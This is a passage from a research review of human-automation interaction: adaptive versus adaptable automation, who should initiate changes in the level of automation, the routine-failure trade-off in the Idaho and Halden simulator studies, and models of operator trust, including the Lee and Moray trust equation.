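A team with several of the same members later failed to repeat the result in a busier setting. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used the same index but gave students two more tasks, watching gauges for faults and keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. They analysed 36 students, half of them yoked. The adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks or in workload, and tracking error was slightly higher in the adaptive group, at 29.8 against 28.1.

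One result did favour the adaptive system. Among students whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation, those in the yoked group remembered fewer instrument readings than those in the adaptive group. This is a narrow result from an experiment that tested many possible differences. Bailey and colleagues also explain that some earlier reports of brain-triggered automation looked more favourable because the researchers had compared the intended rule with its reverse, which was designed to make engagement worse.

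### Matching the help to the work

One possible reason for the mixed results is that the automation often helped with the wrong thing. Taylor and colleagues tested this in *What to Automate* by having students drive a simulated ground vehicle, look for threats and watch a map for changes. In some trials, the automation supported the kind of mental work in demand, and in others it did not. Matched automation that switched on as demand rose improved performance more than fixed automation did. Mismatched automation helped much less and sometimes raised workload, which the researchers attributed to it distracting students more than it helped them.

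Kaber and colleagues (2005) found a related pattern in a simulated air traffic task. Students cleared aircraft to land while watching a gauge in their spare moments, and the system added automation when they began to neglect the gauge. They performed better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions. For a control room, this suggests that a system may correctly detect an overload but still do little good if it offers diagnostic advice when the operator needs the valve positions read out.

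### The Idaho process-control experiment

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), from Idaho National Laboratory, reports the comparison that most resembles plant work. It used an invented chemical plant that mixed hot water with a fictional chemical and supplied two customers. The operator had to keep four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations within limits. The researchers intended the two product streams to resemble the electricity and heat supplied by a small reactor.

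The 16 participants were laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. They spent about ten hours on the experiment over five sessions, and had to run the process manually for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the scored trials began. Each of them used four versions of the system:

- In the manual version, the participant set every valve, pump and heater.
- In the intermediate version, the computer warned when a quantity was about to leave its limits, proposed a remedy and carried it out if the participant confirmed.
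- In the adaptable version, the participant could hand over any of four parts of the process, although a part could go to the computer only if the parts upstream of it had gone too.
- In the automatic version, the computer ran everything and the participant watched, with the option of taking back individual valves and pumps.

Some trials included a normal change, such as a customer's order for a stronger mixture. In others, a pump began to deliver too little without explicit warning, or its automatic control failed. The researchers measured how many seconds in each minute at least one quantity was out of range.

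| Version | Minute before a normal change | Minute during it | Minute after it | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

In normal operation, performance is worst with manual control and best with automatic control, and after a fault the order is exactly reversed. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would perform almost as well as the automatic version in normal operation and better than the intermediate one after a fault. It did perform almost as well as the automatic version in normal operation, but after a fault it was no better than the intermediate one, falling roughly midway between manual and automatic. That is about what one would expect if its users had handed over part of the process and lost track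 of that part.

The averages should be treated with caution because Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests and individuals differed greatly. The best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range after a fault, and the worst averaged 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 fault trials, which must be close to half of all shutdowns after faults. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the automatic version, because participants using it had to switch a faulty pump to manual before correcting its flow, while those already working manually could correct it at once. Part of the extra delay may come from this additional step rather than from a loss of awareness.

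Three times in each trial, the screen froze and participants answered questions testing their awareness of what was out of range and what had happened in the past three minutes. On the question about recent events, they scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode, a gap too small to explain a delay almost three times as long. The questions were probably too easy to reveal a difference in awareness.

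Participants rated the adaptable version the most stable and least complex of the four, and they reported a lower workload with it than with manual or intermediate control. An earlier Idaho experiment with 101 psychology students, who had only an hour with the system, found no difference between adaptable and intermediate automation. Neither experiment included a version in which the system initiated changes in the level of automation, so the results apply only to adaptable automation.

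### Other evidence from process control and air traffic

Ting and colleagues (2010) tested system-initiated adaptive automation on a process task. Graduate students supervised a simulated cabin air system in which the number of automatically controlled quantities varied with their heart and brain signals. They performed better and reported less strain than with automation that responded to errors. O'Hara and Higgins call the error-triggered system non-adaptive, but under their own classification it looks like a performance trigger. The experiment therefore seems to show that one trigger worked better than another, but not whether either works better than fixed automation.

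Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) used a simulated nuclear reactor shutdown, also with graduate students. Full automation followed a timetable, and its share of the time varied between conditions. More automation improved performance and reduced workload but worsened situation awareness. Because the timetable did not respond to the operator or the plant, the study shows the effects of the amount of automation, not of adapting it.

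The air traffic control study *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the real job. Its 12 participants were finishing three years of controller training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each handled two 15-minute scenarios that began with light traffic and ended with heavy traffic. In one, the display changed whenever the student's workload, as estimated from brain signals, exceeded a personal threshold. It then hid all but the critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, drew an animated box around conflict alerts and removed aircraft irrelevant to the sector.

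The help came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended. Response times also improved (p = 0.045, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 22). These times measured interface tasks, such as opening a menu and confirming an entry, so they do not show that aircraft were better separated. The controllers' workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues treat them as confirming the benefit. The brain-based workload index fell in heavy traffic when help was available, but the same index switched the help on.

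The larger problem is that the comparison scenario gave controllers no help, so nobody knows whether a cleaner display left on throughout would have worked just as well. That would be cheaper, and controllers would not have to wear electrodes.

The CODA project's real-time simulation in 2025 involved four controllers. A group that small can reveal faults in a design, since one controller misreading a message shows that the message can mislead, but it cannot establish a benefit. Even if all four had worked both with and without the system and done better with it, that result would happen by chance one time in 16 if the system made no difference, which is more often than the one in 20 that researchers usually accept.

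### Who should start the change?

In a 1988 passage that Prinzel and colleagues quote, Rouse argued that the system will often have to start the change in automation level, because an operator who needs help is already overloaded and poorly placed to arrange it. Supporters of operator control reply that an unrequested change is itself a disturbance, and that operators who choose the level know what they have handed over.

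In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, some students could press the space bar to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. Each had a yoked partner who got the same bursts of automation without asking for them. The students who chose when to automate had 43 per cent more error in managing the fuel tanks than their partners, and rated their workload at 73 out of 100, against 61 for their partners. Being able to time the help did not make up for the effort of deciding when to use it.

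The researchers then compared these students with the brain-triggered group from their first experiment. Workload was about 20 per cent lower with the brain trigger, and nothing else differed significantly. They concluded that an adaptable system may overburden operators. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, so the students were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

The button was also a poor version of operator control. Each press automated the tracking for only ten seconds, after which the task came back whether or not the student was ready. Most students rarely used it, automating the tracking about 7 per cent of the time. Students who pressed it more tracked worse and felt busier, perhaps because pressing it distracted them or because struggling students pressed it more. In a control room, an operator would more likely hand over a whole line-up and get it back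 when it was finished, so one decision would save several minutes of work.

In a study by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervised several unmanned vehicles with three levels of support. They performed better and were more confident when they commanded the changes in level than when their own performance triggered them, but their workload was also higher. The researchers suggested that making the decision kept students involved and made the system more predictable. The two studies agree that commanding the changes takes more effort, but they differ on whether the effort is worthwhile.

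Li and colleagues (2013) tested a combination of both approaches. Students moved a simulated robot arm to a set position, with automation that could help them avoid collisions and follow a path, either by guiding them or by taking control. In the hybrid version, the level of automation changed when the student chose to change it or when performance dropped, and the student could override the system's changes. The researchers compared this with three other versions: one where only the student could change the level, one where only a drop in performance could change it, and one with a fixed division of work. The hybrid generally led to better performance and lower workload, and the students preferred it to the other three.

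When Li and colleagues asked about the two triggers separately, the students preferred command. It made them feel more in control, and the performance trigger sometimes confused them by changing the level unexpectedly. O'Hara and Higgins found the same general preference across the studies they reviewed. Preference affects whether operators will leave a system switched on, though it is not evidence of better performance. The success of the hybrid version suggests that people will accept changes they did not ask for if they can reverse them.

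### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the machine must sometimes be able to act without being asked. Even an operator who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to respond, fail to respond or respond wrongly. They consider it reasonable to authorise the machine to step in if it can detect that this has happened. They use the term "co-agency" for an arrangement in which both the operator and the system can start a change.

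A machine that monitors an operator can detect two kinds of error. In what Inagaki and Sheridan call an alpha error, the operator has not taken an action the situation needs. For example, the pressure in a vessel is approaching its limit and nobody has opened the relief path. In a beta error, the operator takes an action that is inappropriate in the situation, such as closing that path while the pressure is still rising. The machine can respond to either error with a warning, or it can intervene by taking the missing action itself or by blocking or reversing the wrong one.

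Wrong actions are harder to handle, because the operator usually has a reason for them. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) lists interference with properly working automation among seven ways this collaboration can break down. The crew at Three Mile Island interfered in this way when they cut back the emergency cooling. A system that blocked the command would have kept the water flowing, but blocking it could be disastrous if a sensor had failed and the crew had correctly worked out that the automation was wrong.

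Itoh and Inagaki (2014) tested how far a machine should go when skilled drivers in a moving simulator began to change lanes with another vehicle too close. One version of the system alerted the drivers, another stiffened the steering wheel, and a third overrode their steering and moved the car to a safe position. The override was the most effective at preventing collisions, while the alert and the stiff wheel gave similar results. Drivers found all three acceptable but rated the override lowest. O'Hara and Higgins object that the experiment had no fixed-automation group, but that matters less here because the useful comparison is between warning a person and overruling them.

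The case for letting the machine act also depends on what happens if it acts wrongly. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the equipment, but it usually leaves the plant in a safer state. Air traffic control often has no equivalent safe action. Turning an aircraft unnecessarily may put it in the path of another, and the controller then has to deal with a conflict that the machine created.

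### When each side's case holds

Who should control the level of automation depends first on how much time there is to act. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and hand over a task. Leaving the decision to the operator then won't help with a fault that does its damage in 20 seconds, however good the operator's judgement.

Operator command has the stronger case when the work changes slowly, one command hands over a substantial task, and the operator can see what the automation is doing with it. Planned work such as a plant start-up meets these conditions. Evidence from Kidwell and colleagues suggests that the extra effort can then be worthwhile. But in the Idaho results, being free to choose the level did not prepare participants for a fault in the part they had handed over, which limits what a designer can expect from operator command.

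System-initiated change is easier to justify when there is too little time for a command, or when the operator has plainly missed a necessary action. The system's response must also be well defined and do little harm if it proves unnecessary. A measured plant condition or a missed step is a better trigger than an estimate of the operator's mental state, because the crew can learn in advance what will set off the change. The brain-signal experiments do not yet justify wider use of system-initiated change. Their clearest benefit over a yoked group came from a single tracking task, and it disappeared when students had several tasks to manage.

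The hybrid arrangement that Li and colleagues tested falls between these cases and is the most promising. When there is time for a person to respond, the system can propose a change or make one that the operator can reverse. As that time shrinks, the operator has less chance to veto a change, until the system is in effect acting alone. A crew working this way would command or approve nearly every change in ordinary operation, and would see the system act on its own mainly in fast, dangerous events.

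## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In the Idaho process-control experiment, the fully automatic version kept the plant steadiest in normal operation but left it out of range longest after a fault. Researchers call this pattern the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Researchers who support this idea also expect higher degrees of automation to reduce workload, as long as the automation works. If they are right about failures, an adaptive system that adds automation during a busy spell also makes any failure in that spell harder to handle.

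### How automation might slow recovery

Suppose a computer takes over a valve line-up. The operator has less to do and turns to another task, perhaps a pump test. The pump test does not depend on the valve positions, so the operator stops looking at them and soon no longer knows which valves are open. If the computer then stops halfway or sets a valve wrongly, then before moving any valves the operator has to notice the problem and work out how far the line-up had got. An operator doing the line-up by hand would already know most of this.

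Poorer memory of what the automation did may add to the delay. People remember information they produced themselves better than information they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who chose which valve to move is therefore more likely to remember its position than one who watched a computer choose.

In a study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), participants had to keep several quantities in a changing process on target. With more automation, they controlled the process better, did better on a second task and rated their workload lower, but they also had poorer awareness and controlled the process worse by hand after the automation broke down.

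Lower workload can, however, free people to pay closer attention. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) gave people an aid for dealing with faults in a spacecraft's simulated air system. At the lowest of three levels of automation, the aid guided the search for the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, and at the highest, it also carried out the repair unless the participant objected. When the aid failed completely, people at the middle level had more trouble finding faults than people at the highest, who had used the time saved on repairs to examine earlier faults more closely.

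Earlier findings on partly automated cars are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). In some studies, but not others, drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Whether the trade-off appears may therefore depend on what people do with the attention that automation frees.

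### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them tested the trade-off. It combined 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked each study's conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly.

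They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (C − D) / N

Tau is (C − D) / N, where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If scores rise at every step, tau is +1. If one pair goes the other way, tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = +0.33. The researchers averaged tau across studies for each of six measures.

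| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after return to manual | 3 | 0 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

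The signs in the table mostly fit the trade-off. The routine benefit is well supported (p < 0.001). The drawback after a failure is also statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from nine studies that disagree. In five of them, people recovered less well from a failure at higher degrees of automation. Three showed almost no relationship, and in one people recovered slightly better.

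The evidence on workload is weaker than the published p value of 0.056 implies. The t statistic reported with it, −1.28 from 12 studies, gives a one-tailed p value of about 0.11.

The awareness result has a different problem. Besides directly testing what people knew, the researchers also counted certain errors, such as missing an event because the automation gave no alert, as signs of lost awareness. That error is itself a failure to cope when the automation fails, so part of the apparent link between poor awareness and poor recovery may come from how the researchers measured awareness.

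Tau uses only rankings, so an average of −0.34 could come from delays of one second or one minute. A designer needs to know the actual delay, because the decision depends on how much automation helps in routine work, how much harm a failure does and how often failures happen. Suppose automation saves 20 seconds on each of 1,000 line-ups and adds 60 seconds to recovery in the one line-up where it fails. It saves more than five hours in total, but that may not justify the 60-second delay if a pump is running against a closed valve at the time.

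The researchers also looked for where the trade-off becomes steep. Six studies compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also recommended or chose an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over the choice of action. In a line-up, this would mean that software can safely highlight a misplaced valve, but letting it decide which valve to move is riskier.

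The −0.90 is much less secure than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured return-to-manual performance, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both. Their results make the boundary a reasonable hypothesis, but other laboratories need to test it before designers treat it as a rule. The meta-analysis does not support the common advice that a medium level of automation is best, since it found no degree below which extra automation brought benefits without added risk.

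### Licensed crews at Halden

Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. Wickens and Onnasch's team agreed that the shortage of real operators in complex settings was an obvious weakness. A full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant, allows a more realistic test. The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has used such simulators to study automation since the 1990s.

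*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies. In the oldest, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these classifications from simulator records of how often and how long controllers, protection systems and automatic sequences were active, and how much operators did by hand. Different reasonable formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible. The degree of automation is easy to rank when an experimenter changes one aid and holds everything else constant, but much harder in a realistic plant, where dozens of automatic devices respond to the same event.

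In a 2009 study, researchers looked directly for moments when crews lost track of the plant. The automation took the simulated reactor from a cold start to 50 per cent power and did basic monitoring, while the operators stepped in when systems failed. Lapses seemed likely because the operators were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant. A process expert recorded when a crew appeared to be "out of the loop", and the researchers also searched awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable lapses and 127 cases where the crew was in the loop. After experts examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

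This is some evidence that lapses were neither frequent nor severe. But the search covered only work with highly automated control, so it could not show whether the crews would have done better with less automation. It also relied heavily on expert judgement about what counted as a true lapse.

The other two studies, both from 2002, compared degrees of automation in computerised procedures, which are on-screen operating instructions with software that may also check plant data or carry out steps. One used FITNESS, the French prototype for which O'Hara and Higgins had found no published evaluation. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine operation (p < 0.014), but the degree of automation had no significant effect on how well they handled failures, their awareness or their workload.

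The FITNESS study was probably too small to settle much. If each person worked at all three degrees of automation, the reported statistics imply only six participants. They worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as licensed operators and in another as mostly engineers.

The other 2002 study led to the main challenge to the trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported on eight crews of licensed operators. Each crew worked with a manual procedure and with three degrees of automated support. The crews spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves and checking that each relief valve shut again. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew could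 stop the flow by closing a separate block valve on the same line.

The stuck valve became more important as the scenario went on. The researchers introduced a disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a condenser pump, that triggered the plant's pressure relief system. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall fast. An automatic reactor shutdown then triggered the relief system again.

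Crews' awareness scores rose as the procedure became more automated, and the degree of automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in those scores. If the trade-off had held, crews would have known less and responded worse with more automation. Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

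### Five objections and the answers to them

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the trade-off. Their main objection was that the failed relief valve was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working and gave no wrong advice. A proper test would make the procedure system disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition. They thought it plausible that a working fault-management system would help crews manage faults, and that more of this help would be better.

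The distinction is sound, but this case is less clear-cut than the objection implies. The stuck valve left the conditions for the next step unmet, so the procedure system could not continue. The crew lost the system's help at that point, even though it was working as designed.

The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation had brought any benefit or test the trade-off as a whole. However, this does not explain why the expected harm was missing. Poorer recovery at higher degrees of automation is a separate prediction that researchers can test without measuring the routine benefit.

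The sharpest disagreement was over the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant quantities had been, and the researchers scored how closely those ratings agreed with experts'. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or shut. They also thought the scores partly reflected general knowledge of the plant.

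The point about the valve's position is strong, because an operator needs to know that position to respond. General knowledge is a weaker explanation for the rise in scores, because the same crews worked at all four degrees of automation and would have known the plant about equally well each time. More automation may have helped operators recognise which information mattered, but the scores do not show that they knew the state of the plant better when the valve stuck.

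The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. With more automation, they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the first result as support for the lumberjack model but gave it little weight because measured performance did not change. The operators may have given these ratings because the system was new to them. Or they may have found the automation harder to work with and compensated with extra effort, in which case a more demanding scenario might have exposed the problem.

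Finally, eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting a real effect of an assumed size. A large effect in these scenarios is therefore unlikely, although the analysis could have missed a smaller one.

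Each crew also faced a stuck relief valve in all four of its scenarios, so the problem is very unlikely to have surprised them every time. But crews still varied widely in whether and when they closed the block valve, which suggests they had not simply learned the answer.

### Which failures each side tested

Much of the dispute comes from comparing different combinations of plant and automation conditions. The examples below use the four combinations from the earlier table of accidents. "Disturbed" covers plant faults that have not yet become emergencies.

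| | Automation working | Automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant or traffic normal** | The routine tasks in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure performance here. | Air traffic controllers handle ordinary traffic while their conflict-detection aid is unreliable. |
| **Plant or traffic disturbed** | At Halden, a relief valve sticks open and the procedure system stops as designed. | In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, the fault-finding aid fails while the air system has a fault. |

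The meta-analysis compares the left and right columns of the table. The Halden study belongs mainly in the bottom-left cell, so it cannot refute the claim that automation failures are harder to recover from in highly automated systems. It is more relevant to emergencies in which the automation works, and it gives no sign that more automated procedures left licensed crews less able to cope with them.

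The study still has some bearing on the proposed mechanism. If automating the valve test had made crews less attentive to the valves, they should have been slower to deal with the one that stuck, whatever caused the fault. The researchers found no such delay.

There is very little evidence from professionals on automation failures themselves. The 20 controllers in the top-right cell were in Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), one of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis. They tended to do worse with the unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

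Supporters of the trade-off also point to accidents involving experienced crews. Gawron (2019) documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and 58 per cent of them were later classified as involving pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. The problem therefore extends beyond students in laboratories. But a list of accidents leaves out flights on which crews recovered without harm, so it cannot show whether recovery becomes less likely as the degree of automation rises.

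Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that such a trade-off can be predicted, because they share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather build design principles from observations of complex work than deduce performance from a general model. In their view, the trade-off could still appear in some plants and tasks, but a designer could not assume it in advance.

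### What counts as an automation failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to explain how people respond to it. The narrow definition covers only the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function. This would exclude the Asiana crash at San Francisco, where the autothrottle was working as designed. The broad definition covers any unexpected behaviour by the automation, which would include so many events that a prediction about "failures" would mean little.

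Their alternative was a taxonomy of the ways in which automation can cause trouble for the people using it:

- An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power.
- A systemic failure arises from the way parts work together, as when a faulty sensor misleads a controller that is itself sound.
- A human-automation interaction breakdown occurs when the design does not suit its users, for example because the automation can enter a mode they do not know about.

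They put human and organisational slips, such as switching off a system by accident, in a separate group.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why these differences could matter. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the aircraft's MCAS system, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. The designers expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and also caused alarms and instrument errors, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS began to act. An experiment in which an aid simply stops working would not reproduce that confusion.

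Van Paassen and colleagues argue that what matters to operators is the function they have lost. Operators regard any loss of support as an automation failure, even if it comes from a sensor that an engineer may not consider part of the automation. By that standard, the halted procedure at Halden counts as an automation failure, though a mild one, because the system stopped visibly and did not mislead the crew.

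The journal published 15 commentaries on the taxonomy. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposed widening it further to cover groups of people and machines working together. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues for concentrating on displays, because accidents also happen when automation performs as designed but the crew cannot tell what it is doing. These proposals serve different purposes, since a display designer can use the focus on displays directly, while an experimenter needs to know exactly which fault to introduce.

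A more serious criticism is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each category of failure. If operators recover equally well from a broken controller and from a working controller with a bad sensor, the distinction may help engineers repair the system but not help predict how operators will respond. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this needs testing, and they have begun simulator experiments at Halden on systemic failures. They have also revised the taxonomy to include failures that arise because designers did not foresee a situation.

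Existing experiments cover too few kinds of failure to fill this gap. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) applied the taxonomy to research on driving automation and found only two studies with a systemic failure. Most of the others involved interaction breakdowns, often in similar situations where the driver had to take over. The commentators disagreed about much else, but none of them argued that the failures usually studied are representative of real work.

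### A larger test of return to manual

A University of Western Australia study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), has since tested recovery from automation failures with far more people. It randomly assigned 204 students to two versions of a simulated air traffic control task, with 102 in each. The students had to accept aircraft into a sector, hand them on to the next sector and prevent conflicts between aircraft.

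In the lower-degree version, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which were in conflict and change an aircraft's altitude if necessary. In the higher-degree version, the automation found the conflicts and changed the altitude itself. The two versions were therefore on opposite sides of the boundary the meta-analysis had identified, between analysing information and choosing an action.

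Over three half-hour scenarios, the automation dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed six, which the students had to notice and act on. Students with higher-degree automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations), but did not resolve significantly fewer of them (p = 0.14).

This is good evidence for one part of the trade-off because the automation itself failed, the groups were large and the assignment was random. The study also estimates the size of the delay, which the meta-analysis could not do. It gives less support to the rest of the trade-off. Workload was slightly lower with higher-degree automation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The researchers did not measure awareness, so the study does not show that a loss of awareness caused the delay.

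Students with lower-degree automation responded faster, but they also intervened more often when aircraft were not in conflict. They may have been readier to act as well as better informed, and Griffiths and colleagues did not test how much that readiness explains their speed.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a student's state before a failure predicted recovery. If it did, an adaptive system might be able to step in early. Every three minutes the task paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. For each missed conflict, the researchers averaged the student's two most recent ratings and compared the result with that student's own average.

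| Change from the student's own average | Odds of resolving a missed conflict |
|---|---|
| Workload one point higher | Lower by a factor of 1.75 |
| Fatigue one point higher | Lower by a factor of 1.40 |
| Trust one point higher | Higher by a factor of 1.36 |

These figures combine both degrees of automation. Engagement did not predict recovery in the combined results, and none of the four ratings predicted how quickly students responded. Students who were generally more tired than others also resolved slightly fewer of the missed conflicts. Allowing the effects to differ between the two degrees of automation did not improve the predictions.

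Students missed more failures when they felt busier than usual, even with higher-degree automation. This complicates the usual explanation of the trade-off, which is that people miss failures because automation leaves them with too little to do. Attention could suffer both from too little work on a quiet shift and from too much in heavy traffic. If so, a system that adds automation as workload rises would have to relieve the operator enough to make up for the slower recovery that comes with a higher degree of automation.

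The predictions are not yet stable enough to set an invoking threshold. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 students and the same higher-degree automation, a rise in trust predicted slower recovery, especially among students whose trust was already high. For them, each one-point rise predicted an extra 9.79 seconds. Workload had no effect, and students with low fatigue recovered faster when their fatigue rose. The group's 2025 experiment reproduced none of these results.

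Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have helped in the newer study because it reflected a better sense of when the automation would succeed. They did not measure whether trust was calibrated this way. The automation failed six times in 90 minutes, often enough for students to learn something about its limits. Students with higher-degree automation also trusted it much more, by 0.95 standard deviations, although both versions missed the same six conflicts and these students took longer to resolve them.

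## How do operators come to trust automation in routine work?

The students' trust in the Western Australian experiment must have depended on more than how often the automation failed. Much of what researchers know about how people come to trust automation goes back to research using a simulated dairy.

### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the simulation and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85 °C counted as product. Hotter milk was burnt and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the vat. The operator set the heater by hand, but could either type in each flow rate for the pump or leave it to an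 automatic controller, which matched the pump's rate to the flow of milk into the plant.

The experimenters made the pump untrustworthy in two ways. It could deliver the wrong flow, or its display could show the wrong flow. Each error could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine combinations. In the rebuilt version the constant error was 10 per cent, so a request for 50 units produced 55. After each run, operators rated their overall trust in the pump, how competent, predictable and dependable they found it, and their faith that it would cope with future situations. They marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line running from "not at all" to "extremely high".

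Muir and Moray found that trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less as their trust rose. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, adds that distrust spread from one part of a machine to another, but not to similar, independent machines. When a pump's display was poor, operators also trusted that pump's control less, even though the control worked well.

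A better-known result, about the order in which trust develops, has not held up well. Psychologists studying couples had proposed that trust in a partner rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order, but the data suggested the reverse, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students and analysed nine, because three had let the plant crash. Dependability was the best predictor at every stage, and at most stages in a second experiment with engineering students. Because the repeat analysed only nine people, and their ratings of these qualities were strongly correlated, the order remains uncertain, and fixed stages of trust are a poor basis for planning training.

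### An equation for trust

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to follow trust over time. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, participants pasteurised simulated orange juice in 60 trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Lee and Moray published an equation fitted to these ratings in 1992. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients. With the products multiplied out and a term for random variation added, it is:

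T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust after the previous one. The coefficient 0.570 means that a little over half of the earlier trust carries over.
- F is the size of the fault, meaning how far the plant departed from what the operator had set. Faults averaging 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no fault counts as 0.
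- P is the performance of the operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

The F(t−1) term cancels part of the loss of trust that the first term carries forward from a fault in the last trial. Its plus sign does not mean that the fault raises trust overall. A size-3 fault immediately lowers trust by 2.22 points. The first term would carry 1.27 of those points into the next trial, but the F(t−1) term adds back 0.89, leaving a loss of 0.38. Similarly, the P(t−1) term has a minus sign because it cancels part of the trust gained from performance in the last trial.

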